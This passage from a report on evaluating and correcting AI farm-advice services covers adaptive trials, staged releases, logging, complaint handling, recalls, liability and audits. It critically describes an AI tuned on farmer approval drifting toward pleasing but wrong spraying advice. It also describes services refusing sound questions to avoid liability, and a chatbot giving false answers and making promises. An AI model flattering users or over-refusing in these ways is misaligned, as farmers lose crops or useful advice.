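The third condition can also fail, because the same sign can mean different things in different seasons. *Controlling the lodging risk of rice* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared the height of rice plants in Taiwan, measured shortly before the heads emerged, with their yield. Taller plants yielded less in 2019 (a correlation of −0.46) but more in 2020 (0.65). The 2019 season was far wetter, with 410 mm of rain in the last ten days before harvest, and more of the rice fell over. The 2019 plants were also about 10 cm taller on average, so extra height may help up to a point and then do harm. An index built on 2020 alone would have rewarded advice that produced taller plants, even in a season like 2019, when taller plants yielded less.

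Adding indicators reduces the error. Athey and colleagues describe an advertisement that attracts clicks but no buyers. It would look successful from clicks alone, and adding the time visitors spend on the seller's website makes the estimate more accurate. For nitrogen advice, the deployer could add the total dose and the share of leaning plants. But in Taiwan the storms came in the last days before harvest, so no measurement in week eight could have included the damage.

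Even if the advice affects yield only through the indicators, a hidden cause may affect both the indicators and the yield. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such causes make an index overestimate the long-term effect. For example, careful farmers may have greener fields and also weed on time. Their high yields come partly from the weeding, so advice that only makes fields greener will raise yields by less than the index predicts. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, the indicator improves but the final outcome gets worse.

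Online companies have the most experience predicting slow effects from quick ones. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of them thought that effects seldom change from good to bad over time. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But these companies can often measure an early version of the outcome they care about, such as this week's visits when they want to predict visits over the year, whereas a farmer's yield can't be measured until harvest.

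The experts also agreed that a company can't validate an index without running at least some long experiments. A deployer should therefore record the index's prediction in week eight, weigh the harvest from a sample of the same farms in week twenty, and compare the two. It can also use these data to test the second condition. If farmers with the new advice yield more or less than other farmers with the same indicators, the index doesn't capture the advice's full effect. When Athey and colleagues ran this test in Riverside, an index built from three or fewer quarters of data clearly failed. They propose building a library of indices that have passed such tests. A library for farm advice would need separate entries for each crop, region and type of advice, since an index that works for planting dates may fail for nitrogen advice.

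### Experiments that adapt as results arrive

In an ordinary trial, researchers decide at the start what share of farmers will get each version of a service. In an adaptive trial, they change the shares as results come in, so that fewer farmers get the worse versions and the researchers learn more about the promising ones.

Kasy and Sautmann (2021), in *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice*, ran an adaptive trial with PxD, which wanted to enrol rice farmers in Odisha in a phone advice service. They tested six kinds of automated call, made at either 10 a.m. or 6:30 p.m. and with a text message sent one hour before, 24 hours before or not at all. A call succeeded if the farmer answered the five questions needed to enrol. Starting in June 2019, they called 10,000 numbers in 17 waves, usually one every two days.

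After each wave, Kasy and Sautmann calculated the probability *p* that each kind of call was the best. A common method, Thompson sampling, would give each kind a share of the next wave equal to *p*. They instead made the share proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which never gives the leader more than half of a wave. This leaves more of the wave for close rivals, which helps researchers find out which call is better. By the end, the leading call had a 75% chance of being the best, and the runner-up had a 13% chance. Their rule would have given the leader about 45% of another wave and the runner-up about 27%.

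PxD's *Adaptive Treatment Assignment of Outreach Enrollment Calls* reports that the best call, made at 10 a.m. with a text message an hour before, enrolled 19.3% of the farmers who got it, while the worst, made at 6:30 p.m. with no text, enrolled 14.5%. Nearly 40% of farmers got the best call and under 4% got the worst. The overall success rate was 18%, compared with an estimated 17.2% if equal numbers of farmers had received each kind of call. The gain was small, roughly 90 extra enrolments among 10,000 farmers, but it cost little.

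In simulations based on three earlier trials, the method was five or six percentage points more likely than equal shares to choose the best option. The paper also claims that, under its rule, the expected loss from choosing a worse option shrinks at the fastest possible rate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that this part of the theorem is false, though the simulations do not depend on it.

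The trial could adapt 17 times in about five weeks because each wave's outcome was known within a day. With a harvest as the outcome and one rainy season a year, 17 waves would take 17 years.

Changing advice before the results arrive is risky. *Prudent-Banker* (2026) describes how an algorithm with delayed feedback may wrongly treat a safe option as inferior and try riskier ones before there is enough evidence. Too much nitrogen, for example, makes leaves greener within weeks, but the plants don't fall over until near harvest. An algorithm that moved farmers each week towards the advice with the greenest fields could have most of them on an excessive dose before any plants fell.

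Kasy and Sautmann also assume that each option's success rate stays the same throughout the trial. That is reasonable for five weeks of phone calls, but not for a farming season. Suppose two versions of a reminder work equally well. Early in the season, 60% of farmers act on either version, and later only 40% do. The deployer sends each version to 500 farmers early on, then sends version A to 200 and version B to 800:

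| | Early: acted / received | Late: acted / received | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 300 / 500 | 80 / 200 | 54% |
| Version B | 300 / 500 | 320 / 800 | 48% |

Version A looks better only because more of its farmers came early. Comparing the versions within each period removes this error. If the deployer recorded each farmer's probability of getting the version they received, weighting farmers by the inverse of that probability also removes it.

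Adaptive trials suit questions with quick answers, such as when to call, how long a message should be, or which wording farmers can repeat correctly. For advice on doses, products and timing, the deployer should keep the share of farmers receiving each version fixed until the harvest.

### Releasing a change in stages

A staged release limits how many farmers a fault can reach while evidence accumulates. For a farm service, it could work like this:

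| Stage | Who gets the new version | What it can reveal | Example of a rule for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert plots | Agronomists, who follow old and new advice on adjoining plots | Wrong doses and timing, lodging | Yield falls by more than 5% on most sites |
| A few villages | About 300 farmers whom staff visit every week | Misunderstanding, inputs that farmers can't afford or find | Any sign of poisoning, or a crop lost to the advice |
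| Some districts | One district in ten, chosen by lottery | Changes in what farmers do, rarer faults | Wrong plans rise by 12 percentage points |
| Nearly everyone | All but a few districts, which keep the old version until harvest | Effects on yield | Severe crop losses rise |

The second stage resembles what PxD calls the "missing middle", which lies between technical tests of a model and an expensive trial. A team tests the service with farmers, fixes what went wrong and tests again, in short cycles. It starts with a small group to find basic problems, such as farmers not seeing where to type a question, while experts look for glaring errors in the answers. The team moves on to a more varied group only after fixing these, and then uses observation, interviews, surveys and comparisons of different versions. PxD sees these cycles as preparation for a randomised trial and still considers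 an impact evaluation essential before delivery at scale. The framework is a proposal, and PxD has not shown that services which follow it do less harm.

In the maize example, releasing the new model to one district in ten would cut the number of farmers asking it each week from 10,000 to 1,000. By the follow-up calls in week two, 2,000 farmers would have received the wrong answer. Even if nobody noticed the error until harvest, the total would be 12,000 instead of 120,000.

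If the new version is better, caution also keeps it from farmers in the other districts. A two-week delay does little harm outside the busiest part of the season, but waiting for a harvest delays the benefit by a year. Removing a banned pesticide from the answers shouldn't wait at all.

Models also change within a growing season. Sharma reports in *How an AI-Based App Is Bridging the Information Gap for India's Farmers* that Farmer.Chat first relied entirely on selected expert material, which left many questions unanswered, and now also uses research databases, decision-support models and local fine-tuning. If a trial lasts a season and the deployer changes the system every month, the result describes a mixture of versions. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem for online companies too.

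One way to learn sooner is to test recommendations and software separately. A recommendation such as "Top-dress maize at knee height in this district" stays the same through many model updates, so agronomists can test it on plots and retest it every few years. Evaluators then only need to check that each new model still gives that recommendation to the right farmers, which takes days. This works for common questions, but not for unusual ones that no plot trial has covered.

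The deployer should write the stopping rules before the release, because a team that has spent months on an update will tend to explain away a bad week. Some rules should stop the release after a single event, such as a farmer falling ill after following dosing advice. Others need a threshold that is seldom crossed by chance, because ten weekly checks at the usual 5% significance level have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

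For the top-dressing fault, suppose staff phone 100 farmers who use the new version and 100 who use the old one each week, and that 10% of each group normally plan to top-dress at the wrong stage. A rule to pause the new version when its group's share of wrong plans is at least 12 points higher would have about a 3% chance of a false alarm over ten weeks. If the fault raised the share of wrong plans to 30%, there would be a more than 90% chance of a pause after the first week's calls. Farmers in one district share weather and dealers, so the true false-alarm rate would be somewhat higher.

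After pausing a faulty version, the deployer should still measure the harvests of the farmers who had it. Sigerson and colleagues note that companies usually end clearly bad experiments early, so their long-run data contain few failures. An index built on such data is based on little evidence about what harm looks like in its early weeks.

### What to record with every answer

Linking a harvest in week twenty to an answer in week three is possible only if the deployer saved the right details at the time:

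| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, prompt and documents | Show which change introduced a fault |
| The exact words the farmer heard or read | Translation can turn "before tasselling" into "after" |
| Place | Links the answer to rain, soil and satellite images |
| Crop, planting date and growth stage | The same advice can be right for one stage and wrong for another |
| Forecasts and other data the system used | The same question may get a different answer the next day |
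| How the farmer came to get this version, and with what probability | Allows a fair comparison between versions |
| What the farmer did, on which plot and when | Separates bad advice from advice that nobody followed |

If a deployer doesn't record which model version answered each farmer, it can miss real harm. Suppose a new model lowers yields by 10%, but half the farmers counted as using it got answers from the old one. The measured loss is then only 5%, and a trial needs four times as many farmers to detect it. Most farmers also ask several questions in a season, and the harvest reflects all the answers. Even if nobody can tell which answer mattered, keeping each village on one version until harvest makes it much easier to compare versions.

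These records may also reveal where a poor family's land is, what it grows, what it owes and when someone was ill. A lender, an input seller or a rival claimant to the land could use this information against the farmer. Removing names helps less than it seems to, because the remaining details can still single out a farm. Suppose a village has 200 farms, five main crops and eight possible planting weeks. Crop and planting week alone divide the farms into 40 groups of about five. Adding plot size in ten bands gives 400 possible combinations, twice the number of farms, so many farms will be the only one in their group.

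The deployer needs the full record for only some farmers. For most, it could store the village and growth stage, keep phone numbers in a separate file, and delete the link between the files after a season or two. It could record exact plots and harvests for a sample of, say, 3,000 consenting farmers, or 2.5% of the 120,000 in the example. Those who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the deployer should compare the two groups on the details it holds for everyone.

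### A system that learns to please

A deployer may be tempted to use quick feedback for training as well as monitoring, for example by fine-tuning its model on answers that farmers liked or by letting an adaptive algorithm favour the style that gets the most thumbs up. The system would then learn to give answers that please farmers immediately, which are not always the ones that help them at harvest.

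Suppose farmers who ask about damaged maize leaves get one of two replies. "Spray today" pleases 80% of them and is right half the time. "Check twenty plants first, and spray only if several have live caterpillars" pleases 60% and is right 90% of the time. If the system gives each reply equally often, 70% of farmers are pleased and 70% of the advice is right. Tuning the system for approval pushes it towards always replying "spray today", which would raise approval to 80% but lower the share of right advice to 50%.

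Sigerson and colleagues collect similar evidence from online platforms. Facebook switched off some of its checks on content quality for a random group of users, mainly those against clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people at first worked harder to refine their searches for the same task, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A farm service that gave vague answers might see questions per farmer rise at first and report the increase as success.

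Those users could eventually tell that the service had got worse. Farmers may blame the rain instead, so their use of an advice service might never fall in response.

Feedback can still safely guide some choices, such as the length of a reply, the voice that reads it or the word for a pest in a local dialect. Doses, products and timing should depend on agronomists' grades and measured harvests. The deployer should also keep some outcomes out of training. If it tunes the system to do well on the two-week call, for instance by sending a reminder the day before, it will no longer learn much from the call about how farmers behave without a reminder.

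## Reporting, correcting and answering for wrong advice

When a deployer finds a fault, it has to warn the farmers who received the wrong advice and help those who followed it. It also needs farmers to report damage, because some harmful answers will pass every check described so far.

### Why few farmers complain

Before a complaint reaches the deployer, a farmer has to follow the advice, notice the damage, suspect that the advice caused it, know where to complain and think it worth the trouble. Suppose a service gives 1,500 harmful answers a year and farmers follow half of them. If 40% of those 750 farmers notice damage, a third of these suspect the advice, and a tenth of those complain, the deployer gets ten complaints a year.

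The hardest step in reporting wrong advice may be suspecting it, since farmers often blame the weather or the seed. Chigozie-Okwum, Jauhar and Jones-Garcia (2026), in *Two forms of critical AI literacy*, argue that farmers need a basic understanding of what AI tools can and cannot do before they can give developers useful feedback. A farmer who doesn't know that a detailed, fluent answer can be wrong has little reason to report one.

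Some complaint procedures also discourage farmers from complaining. Plantix is an app that diagnoses crop diseases from photographs. Under its *Terms of Use* (2023), users can complain by email or by letter to an office in Berlin, but they may not make any "negative, denigrating or defamatory" statement about the company. A farmer who posts that the app ruined her crop could lose her account. Farmers could report damage much more easily by phoning Plantix's regional support centres, which already give advice.

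### Asking farmers what happened

A deployer can avoid most of these obstacles by calling farmers after risky advice. Suppose it places an automated call a few days after each of the 75,000 pesticide answers in the earlier example, to ask whether the farmer sprayed and whether any plants look damaged. If half of the farmers pick up and 3% of those report damage, the deployer gets about 1,125 reports a year.

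Most of these reports will have causes other than harmful advice. Suppose farmers followed 600 of the 1,200 harmful pesticide answers, 300 of those farmers picked up the phone, and 180 could already see damage. About one report in six would then come from a harmful answer. Following up every report at half an hour each would take one person about 14 weeks. As in calls about adoption, the interviewer should bring up the advice last. The calls will still miss losses that develop slowly.

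Extension agents and input dealers see damaged crops on many farms, so they may notice a pattern that no single farmer could. A deployer could pay agents in a few dozen villages to ask where the farmer got advice whenever they see a damaged field. The agents would record every damaged field, not only those whose owners blame the AI, so the deployer could compare AI users with other farmers. Dealers' reports are useful too, but dealers are less neutral because a chatbot competes with their own advice, so the deployer should check those reports against the stored conversations.

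Hotlines help farmers who can't read an app's menus. According to Firstpost, the Indian nonprofit Wadhwani AI is offering a chatbot that connects farmers to the government's Kisan Call Centre, where they can ask for advice and report problems. A complaint line should let callers reach a person, since a speech recogniser that garbled the original question may garble the complaint too. The deployer should count complaints by language. If 20% of users speak Bhojpuri but only 2% of complaints come from them, a poor complaint line is a likelier explanation than better advice.

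### Lessons from pesticide poisoning

Governments share information about pesticide poisonings under Article 6 of the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, so that other countries can consider regulating the products involved. The field section of the standard form consists mostly of closed questions and checklists about the product, how people used it and how it affected them. A national authority then summarises the field report for the treaty's secretariat, and can cover several incidents with the same product in one summary.

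A developing country can also propose adding the product to the treaty's list, which would require exporters to respect an importing country's decision on whether to accept it. The secretariat checks that the proposal is complete and publishes a summary of what happened. A government can therefore act on a few well-described cases without first knowing how common they are, and a deployer should do the same after a confirmed poisoning.

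The system is weakest at the first step, when someone has to report the harm. *The SHPF Toolkit*, a guide to reporting severely hazardous pesticide formulations, describes a 2010 study in Burkina Faso of farmers who used the weedkiller paraquat. The health service had not treated any of them for pesticide exposure, and health workers had no information on pesticides. Clinic records would therefore have contained almost nothing about these farmers, and the harm came to light because researchers asked them. Paraquat should not have been in use, since a regional committee had decided in 2006 to ban it. Burkina Faso reported the cases and proposed listing the product, but governments had still not agreed to list it by 2023.

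Countries may replace the field section with a local form, so a national authority could add a question about who recommended the product (a dealer, an extension agent, a neighbour or an AI service). Deployers should also report suspected poisonings to the authority, because one service's logs will not show whether other services recommend the same product.

### Incident registers and their errors

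Public registers of AI incidents collect cases from news reports, so they miss nearly everything that no journalist covers. In August 2026 the AI Incident Database's *Farmers* page, which lists incidents that harmed farmers, contained only the Chuzhou case. If one answer in 1,000 were harmful, Farmer.Chat's 8 million answers alone would include 8,000 harmful ones.

The Chuzhou entries also contain errors that would mislead anyone using them to prevent a similar incident. The summary in the OECD's register, which is labelled as AI-generated, gives the size of Wu's field as 150 acres instead of 150 mu. The AI Incident Database gives the correct area in its edited description, but one of the machine-translated headlines on the same page still gives it as 150 acres.

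Some reports also changed the name of the chemical. TechSpot identified one of Wu's two herbicides as flufenacet instead of fomesafen, and Strip-Till Farmer, an American trade publication, reported that experts blamed flufenacet for the loss. A deployer that built a test from those reports would check for the wrong herbicide.

The registers' categories create further problems. The OECD's register lists the affected group in Wu's case as "consumers", so a search for harm to farmers might miss it. The AI Incident Database names Wu as both the person harmed and the person who deployed the system. It also groups similar cases that share a cause and an AI system as "variants" of the first one, so a second farmer who lost sesame because of the same app might not add to the count of incidents. But the database accepts variants that no news outlet has reported, so a deployer or extension service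 could add cases directly.

A register would be more useful to other deployers if each entry included the exact question and answer, the crop, the product's active ingredient, the location, and the evidence that the advice caused the damage. Entries should include the original text alongside any translation, but should not identify farmers or their plots.

### Correcting wrong advice, step by step

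Suppose a faulty document causes a service to recommend fomesafen to sesame growers. Every day 40 growers get this advice, and half follow it, spraying three days after they asked. The deployer learns of the problem at the end of the tenth day, when 400 growers have had the advice and 140 have sprayed.

The deployer should block the recommendation before it is certain of the cause. If the report is mistaken, blocking it delays weed advice to a few growers by a day. Agronomists then compare the stored answer with the product's label, and someone inspects a damaged field, since spray drifting from a neighbour's plot or residue in a dirty tank could also kill sesame.

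To find everyone who received the wrong advice, staff should search all stored answers for the active ingredient, its brand names and common misspellings, and then for other answers that drew on the same document. They should also ask lead farmers who else they passed the advice to. Tracing recipients requires the link between phone numbers and conversations, so the deployer shouldn't delete it before the harvest.

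**Warn the farmers in time.** The number of fields that a warning can save falls quickly:

| When the warning arrives | Growers who have not reached their spraying day | Fields it can save |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 120 | 60 |
| One day later | 80 | 40 |
| Two days later | 40 | 20 |
| Three days later | 0 | 0 |

An automated voice message should therefore go to all 400 growers immediately. Staff should also phone the 120, starting with the 40 due to spray the next day. At ten minutes a call, two people could reach those 40 in a morning. The message should begin with the instruction ("Do not spray fomesafen on sesame"), use the same product name as the original answer, and come from a number the farmer already knows. It should ask the farmer to press a key, so staff can see who has not heard it.

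Digital Green's *Terms of Use* (2025) lets users opt out of messages from the apps, except possibly for infrequent, important service announcements. A deployer needs a similar exception for safety warnings so that the warnings reach farmers who have opted out.

**Help for those who have acted.** The 140 growers who have sprayed need advice on saving what they can. Resowing may be possible, but fomesafen can stay in the soil for months and damage the next crop, so an agronomist should choose what to sow. Soybean tolerates fomesafen, but resown sesame might fail too. If following the advice may have poisoned someone, the first call should be about medical help, and the caller should tell the family to take the pesticide container to the clinic. A person should write or check this advice, because the system has just been wrong on the same subject.

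**Repairing the source.** Blocking one product leaves the faulty document in place. Staff also have to correct or remove the document, delete any stored answers that the system reuses, and remove the error from the fine-tuning data. Correcting documents will not help if the fault came from translation or speech recognition.

The deployer should test again by asking the original question in many wordings and in every language the service offers, then repeat the test after each model update. It should also check that soybean growers can still get sound advice about fomesafen, since a crude block may remove good answers along with bad ones.

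### A fertiliser recall in Kenya

Advisory services correcting wrong advice could run into problems similar to those Kenya had when it withdrew substandard fertiliser in 2024. On 20 March the agriculture ministry told the National Cereals and Produce Board, which distributed subsidised fertiliser, to stop deliveries (NTV Kenya, *Govt will compensate only 3000 bags of flagged fertiliser, says CS Linturi*). The board had begun compensating farmers by 24 April, five weeks later (The Star, *Fake fertiliser*, 2024). By then many farmers would already have planted for the long rains.

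Officials gave different accounts of the scale of the problem. According to Fortune (2024), the president said about 7,000 farmers had bought fake fertiliser. The agriculture minister told senators that only 3,000 of 2.3 million bags were substandard. The manufacturer, Kel Chemicals, had sent 69,070 bags to the board's stores, according to The Star (2024). The figures may cover different products, since the minister described fertiliser with 24% phosphorus instead of 26%, and Fortune described quarry dirt in mislabelled bags.

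Farmers had to do much of the work to get compensation. Ng’ang’a reports in *NCPB begins compensating farmers who bought substandard fertiliser* that they had to fill in a form at the depot and bring their original identity card and evidence of purchase, and their details had to match the board's records. Those who had already used the fertiliser would get an equal amount of top-dressing fertiliser, which does not make up for a poor start to the crop. The president had promised free replacements, but the minister said farmers would have to pay an additional fee, and senators objected.

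An advisory service can do better because it knows who received which answer. It should contact the farmers who received wrong advice and not ask them to prove that they had it. It would still have to find out who followed the advice and what they lost.

### Who answers for the loss

Few courts have ruled on who is responsible when an AI answer causes a loss. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court decided China's first case on false AI answers in December 2025. A man had asked a general chatbot about university admissions. It gave him false information about a campus and promised him 100,000 yuan if the answer proved wrong. He sued for 9,999 yuan and lost.

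The court treated the chatbot as a service, not a product. Strict liability, under which a maker pays for a defect even if it took care, applies to products, whereas someone harmed by a service has to show that the provider was at fault. The court didn't expect the company to check every answer, but it held that providers must use the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy and must warn users about the system's limits. For specialist questions that affect people's safety or property, the warning has to be conspicuous and come at the right time and place.

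Wu would have a stronger case than the Hangzhou plaintiff, who had shown no actual loss. Wu lost a crop worth about 150,000 yuan, and the only warning he received was small print at the top of the conversation. A court could still decide that the company had taken reasonable care, or that Wu should have checked a plan for spraying his whole field.

The Secretariat's *AI In Agriculture* lists accountability as one of three tests facing India's Bharat-VISTAAR, and it remains unclear who would pay if the service's advice caused a loss. India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 excludes free services, so a farmer who used a free chatbot may not be able to bring a consumer claim. Courts in India and Kenya also draw on English common law, under which an adviser can be liable for careless advice. But in the leading English case, *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), a bank escaped liability because it had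 disclaimed responsibility when it gave its opinion.

A 2024 EU directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, so an injured person does not have to prove fault. The directive does not cover damage to property used only for work, so it may help a farmer who was poisoned more than one who lost a crop grown for sale.

Deployers' terms usually make the farmer bear the loss from wrong advice. Digital Green, which offers Farmer.Chat to advise farmers, tells users in its terms not to rely on its AI's answers for advice of any kind. The terms limit damages to $100 and send most disputes to individual arbitration in English, under Californian law, unless the user opts out within 30 days. Losing half a hectare of sesame would cost a farmer about $1,000 at Chuzhou prices. It is uncertain whether an Indian or Kenyan court would enforce these terms, but few smallholders could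 afford to challenge them.

FAO's *Terms of Service* (2026) for SheGrows AI, a free WhatsApp service for women farmers in Egypt, also rule out liability for any loss. The terms are at least short and available in Arabic. They advise users to consult local authorities or an expert in person before high-risk decisions, which does not help a woman who uses the service because no expert is nearby.

Such disclaimers may reduce what a deployer has to pay, but they do little to prevent the damage. A warning beside a pesticide dose, telling the farmer to check that the label names the crop, could reduce both the payout and the damage.

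Liability can also affect how closely a deployer looks for faults. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG advises AI providers to keep incident logs and dated versions of their warnings, because Chinese providers that could show good controls have so far won their cases. But a log showing that staff left a known dangerous answer in place for a month would help a farmer suing the deployer, so the deployer's lawyers might prefer that it not look for faults. Courts and regulators could counter this by treating quick correction as evidence of care and a failure to monitor as evidence of fault.

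### Compensation and insurance

The argument for compensation is that the deployer can spread a loss that might ruin one family, and that having to pay gives it a reason to improve the advice. The cost may be manageable. Suppose 300,000 farmers each ask five questions a year, one answer in 1,000 is harmful, farmers follow half of the harmful answers, and each harmful answer followed causes a $100 loss. The total is $75,000 a year, or 25 cents per farmer. That is still more than half of the Rs 33 (roughly 40 cents) that one AI service costs per farmer each year.

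One argument against it is that a single shared fault could cost far more. If 10,000 farmers lost $100 each in one week, the $1 million bill could close a small charity's service. Causes are also hard to prove. CABI's *Risk and Ethics Assessment and the GAIA Ethics Toolkit* (2025) gives the example of a farmer who follows an AI tool's fungicide schedule and still has residues at harvest. The result depends on how closely the farmer followed the schedule, so each side can blame the other.

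Liability could also make services too cautious. If a deployer pays for harmful answers but not for withholding sound ones, it will save money by refusing more questions, even when the farmer's alternative is a dealer who is often wrong. For free public services, a capped fund financed by governments or donors seems better than lawsuits. It could compensate farmers when agronomists confirm that the stored answer was harmful and an interviewer confirms that the farmer followed it. The deployer should cover part of each payment so that it still gains from preventing mistakes.

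Ordinary crop insurance would miss many of these losses. Many schemes for smallholders pay when rainfall or an area's average yield falls below a set level, which avoids the cost of inspecting each farm. If 20 of an area's 10,000 farmers, with plots of similar size, lose 80% of their crop to a wrong herbicide, the average yield falls by only 0.16%, and nobody receives a payment. Down To Earth's *Putting farmers first* argues for combining insurance with credit, seed and advice, so that a measured risk such as drought triggers both a payout and suitable guidance. This would help farmers recover from bad weather, but it would not cover losses from wrong advice when the weather is good.

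A fault that ruined half the crops in an area would probably trigger a payout. The insurer would then be paying for the deployer's mistake, and might raise premiums for everyone unless it could recover the money. Deployers could instead buy liability insurance, and an insurer might require independent tests before offering a policy.

### Who should do the monitoring

Deployers are best placed to monitor from day to day, because they hold the conversations and can change the system. India's official AI platform AIKosh describes how combined data from Farmer.Chat can reveal pest outbreaks and misinformation. But a deployer that grades its own advice also decides what counts as harmful, which answers to check and what to publish. Funding based on the number of farmers reached also gives deployers a reason to avoid strict checks, which may reduce that number or produce an embarrassing figure.

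An outside auditor can check the deployer's measurements once or twice a year. The auditor should draw the sample from the full log, because a deployer that picks the conversations can leave out the bad ones. To test whether the log is complete, the auditor can have people call the service with prepared questions and look for those calls in the log.

The cost of an audit depends mainly on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the service. Reading 3,000 answers at five minutes each takes 250 hours, and making 500 follow-up calls at an hour each takes another 500. At $20 an hour, the audit costs $15,000, which is 5 cents per farmer for a service with 300,000 users but $5 per farmer for one with 3,000. Small services would need to share an auditor or have a funder pay.

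If the deployer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor may hesitate to publish a bad result for fear of losing the contract. A funder could set aside a fixed part of every grant for audits, choose the auditor itself and require publication. Funders also like good news about their projects, so the auditor's right to publish should be settled before the results are known.

GAIA, a project on generative AI for farm advice led by the research institute IFPRI, is preparing a toolkit that covers some of this. CABI is writing it as checklists of questions for developers, covering each stage from the first idea to monitoring after launch. The questions cover risks, legal duties, complaints, improvement and whether farmers can give feedback in non-digital ways. CABI planned a working version for mid-2026 and a full launch in early 2027.

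CABI's slides for the project, *Mitigating risks and maximizing benefits of generative AI in agricultural advisory*, propose an independent audit of the model before launch and automatic sorting of complaints by severity of harm, number of reports and legal implications. Severity is a sensible criterion, but the number of reports will understate harms that farmers cannot trace to the advice, and legal implications may favour people who can afford a lawyer. The number of farmers who received the same answer would be a better guide, and the deployer can count them from its logs.

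The toolkit will help only if developers use it and answer honestly. The Gates Foundation helps fund GAIA and also paid for the AIEP pilots in Kenya and Bihar, so it could require a completed checklist and an outside audit for future grants.

Governments can set similar conditions for the systems they run or buy. China's rules require providers of generative AI to take effective measures to improve accuracy, but the Hangzhou ruling did not turn this into a duty to give correct answers. In India, Bharat-VISTAAR gives farmers information about grievances over government schemes, according to Firstpost, but that is not a way to report a wrong pesticide dose. Without a new law, the government could use its contracts to require, for example, a published error rate for pesticide advice, a deadline for warning farmers and access for outside auditors. Researchers could also request any existing tests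 of the service under India's Right to Information Act, which lets citizens ask public bodies for records, though officials may refuse on the grounds the act allows.
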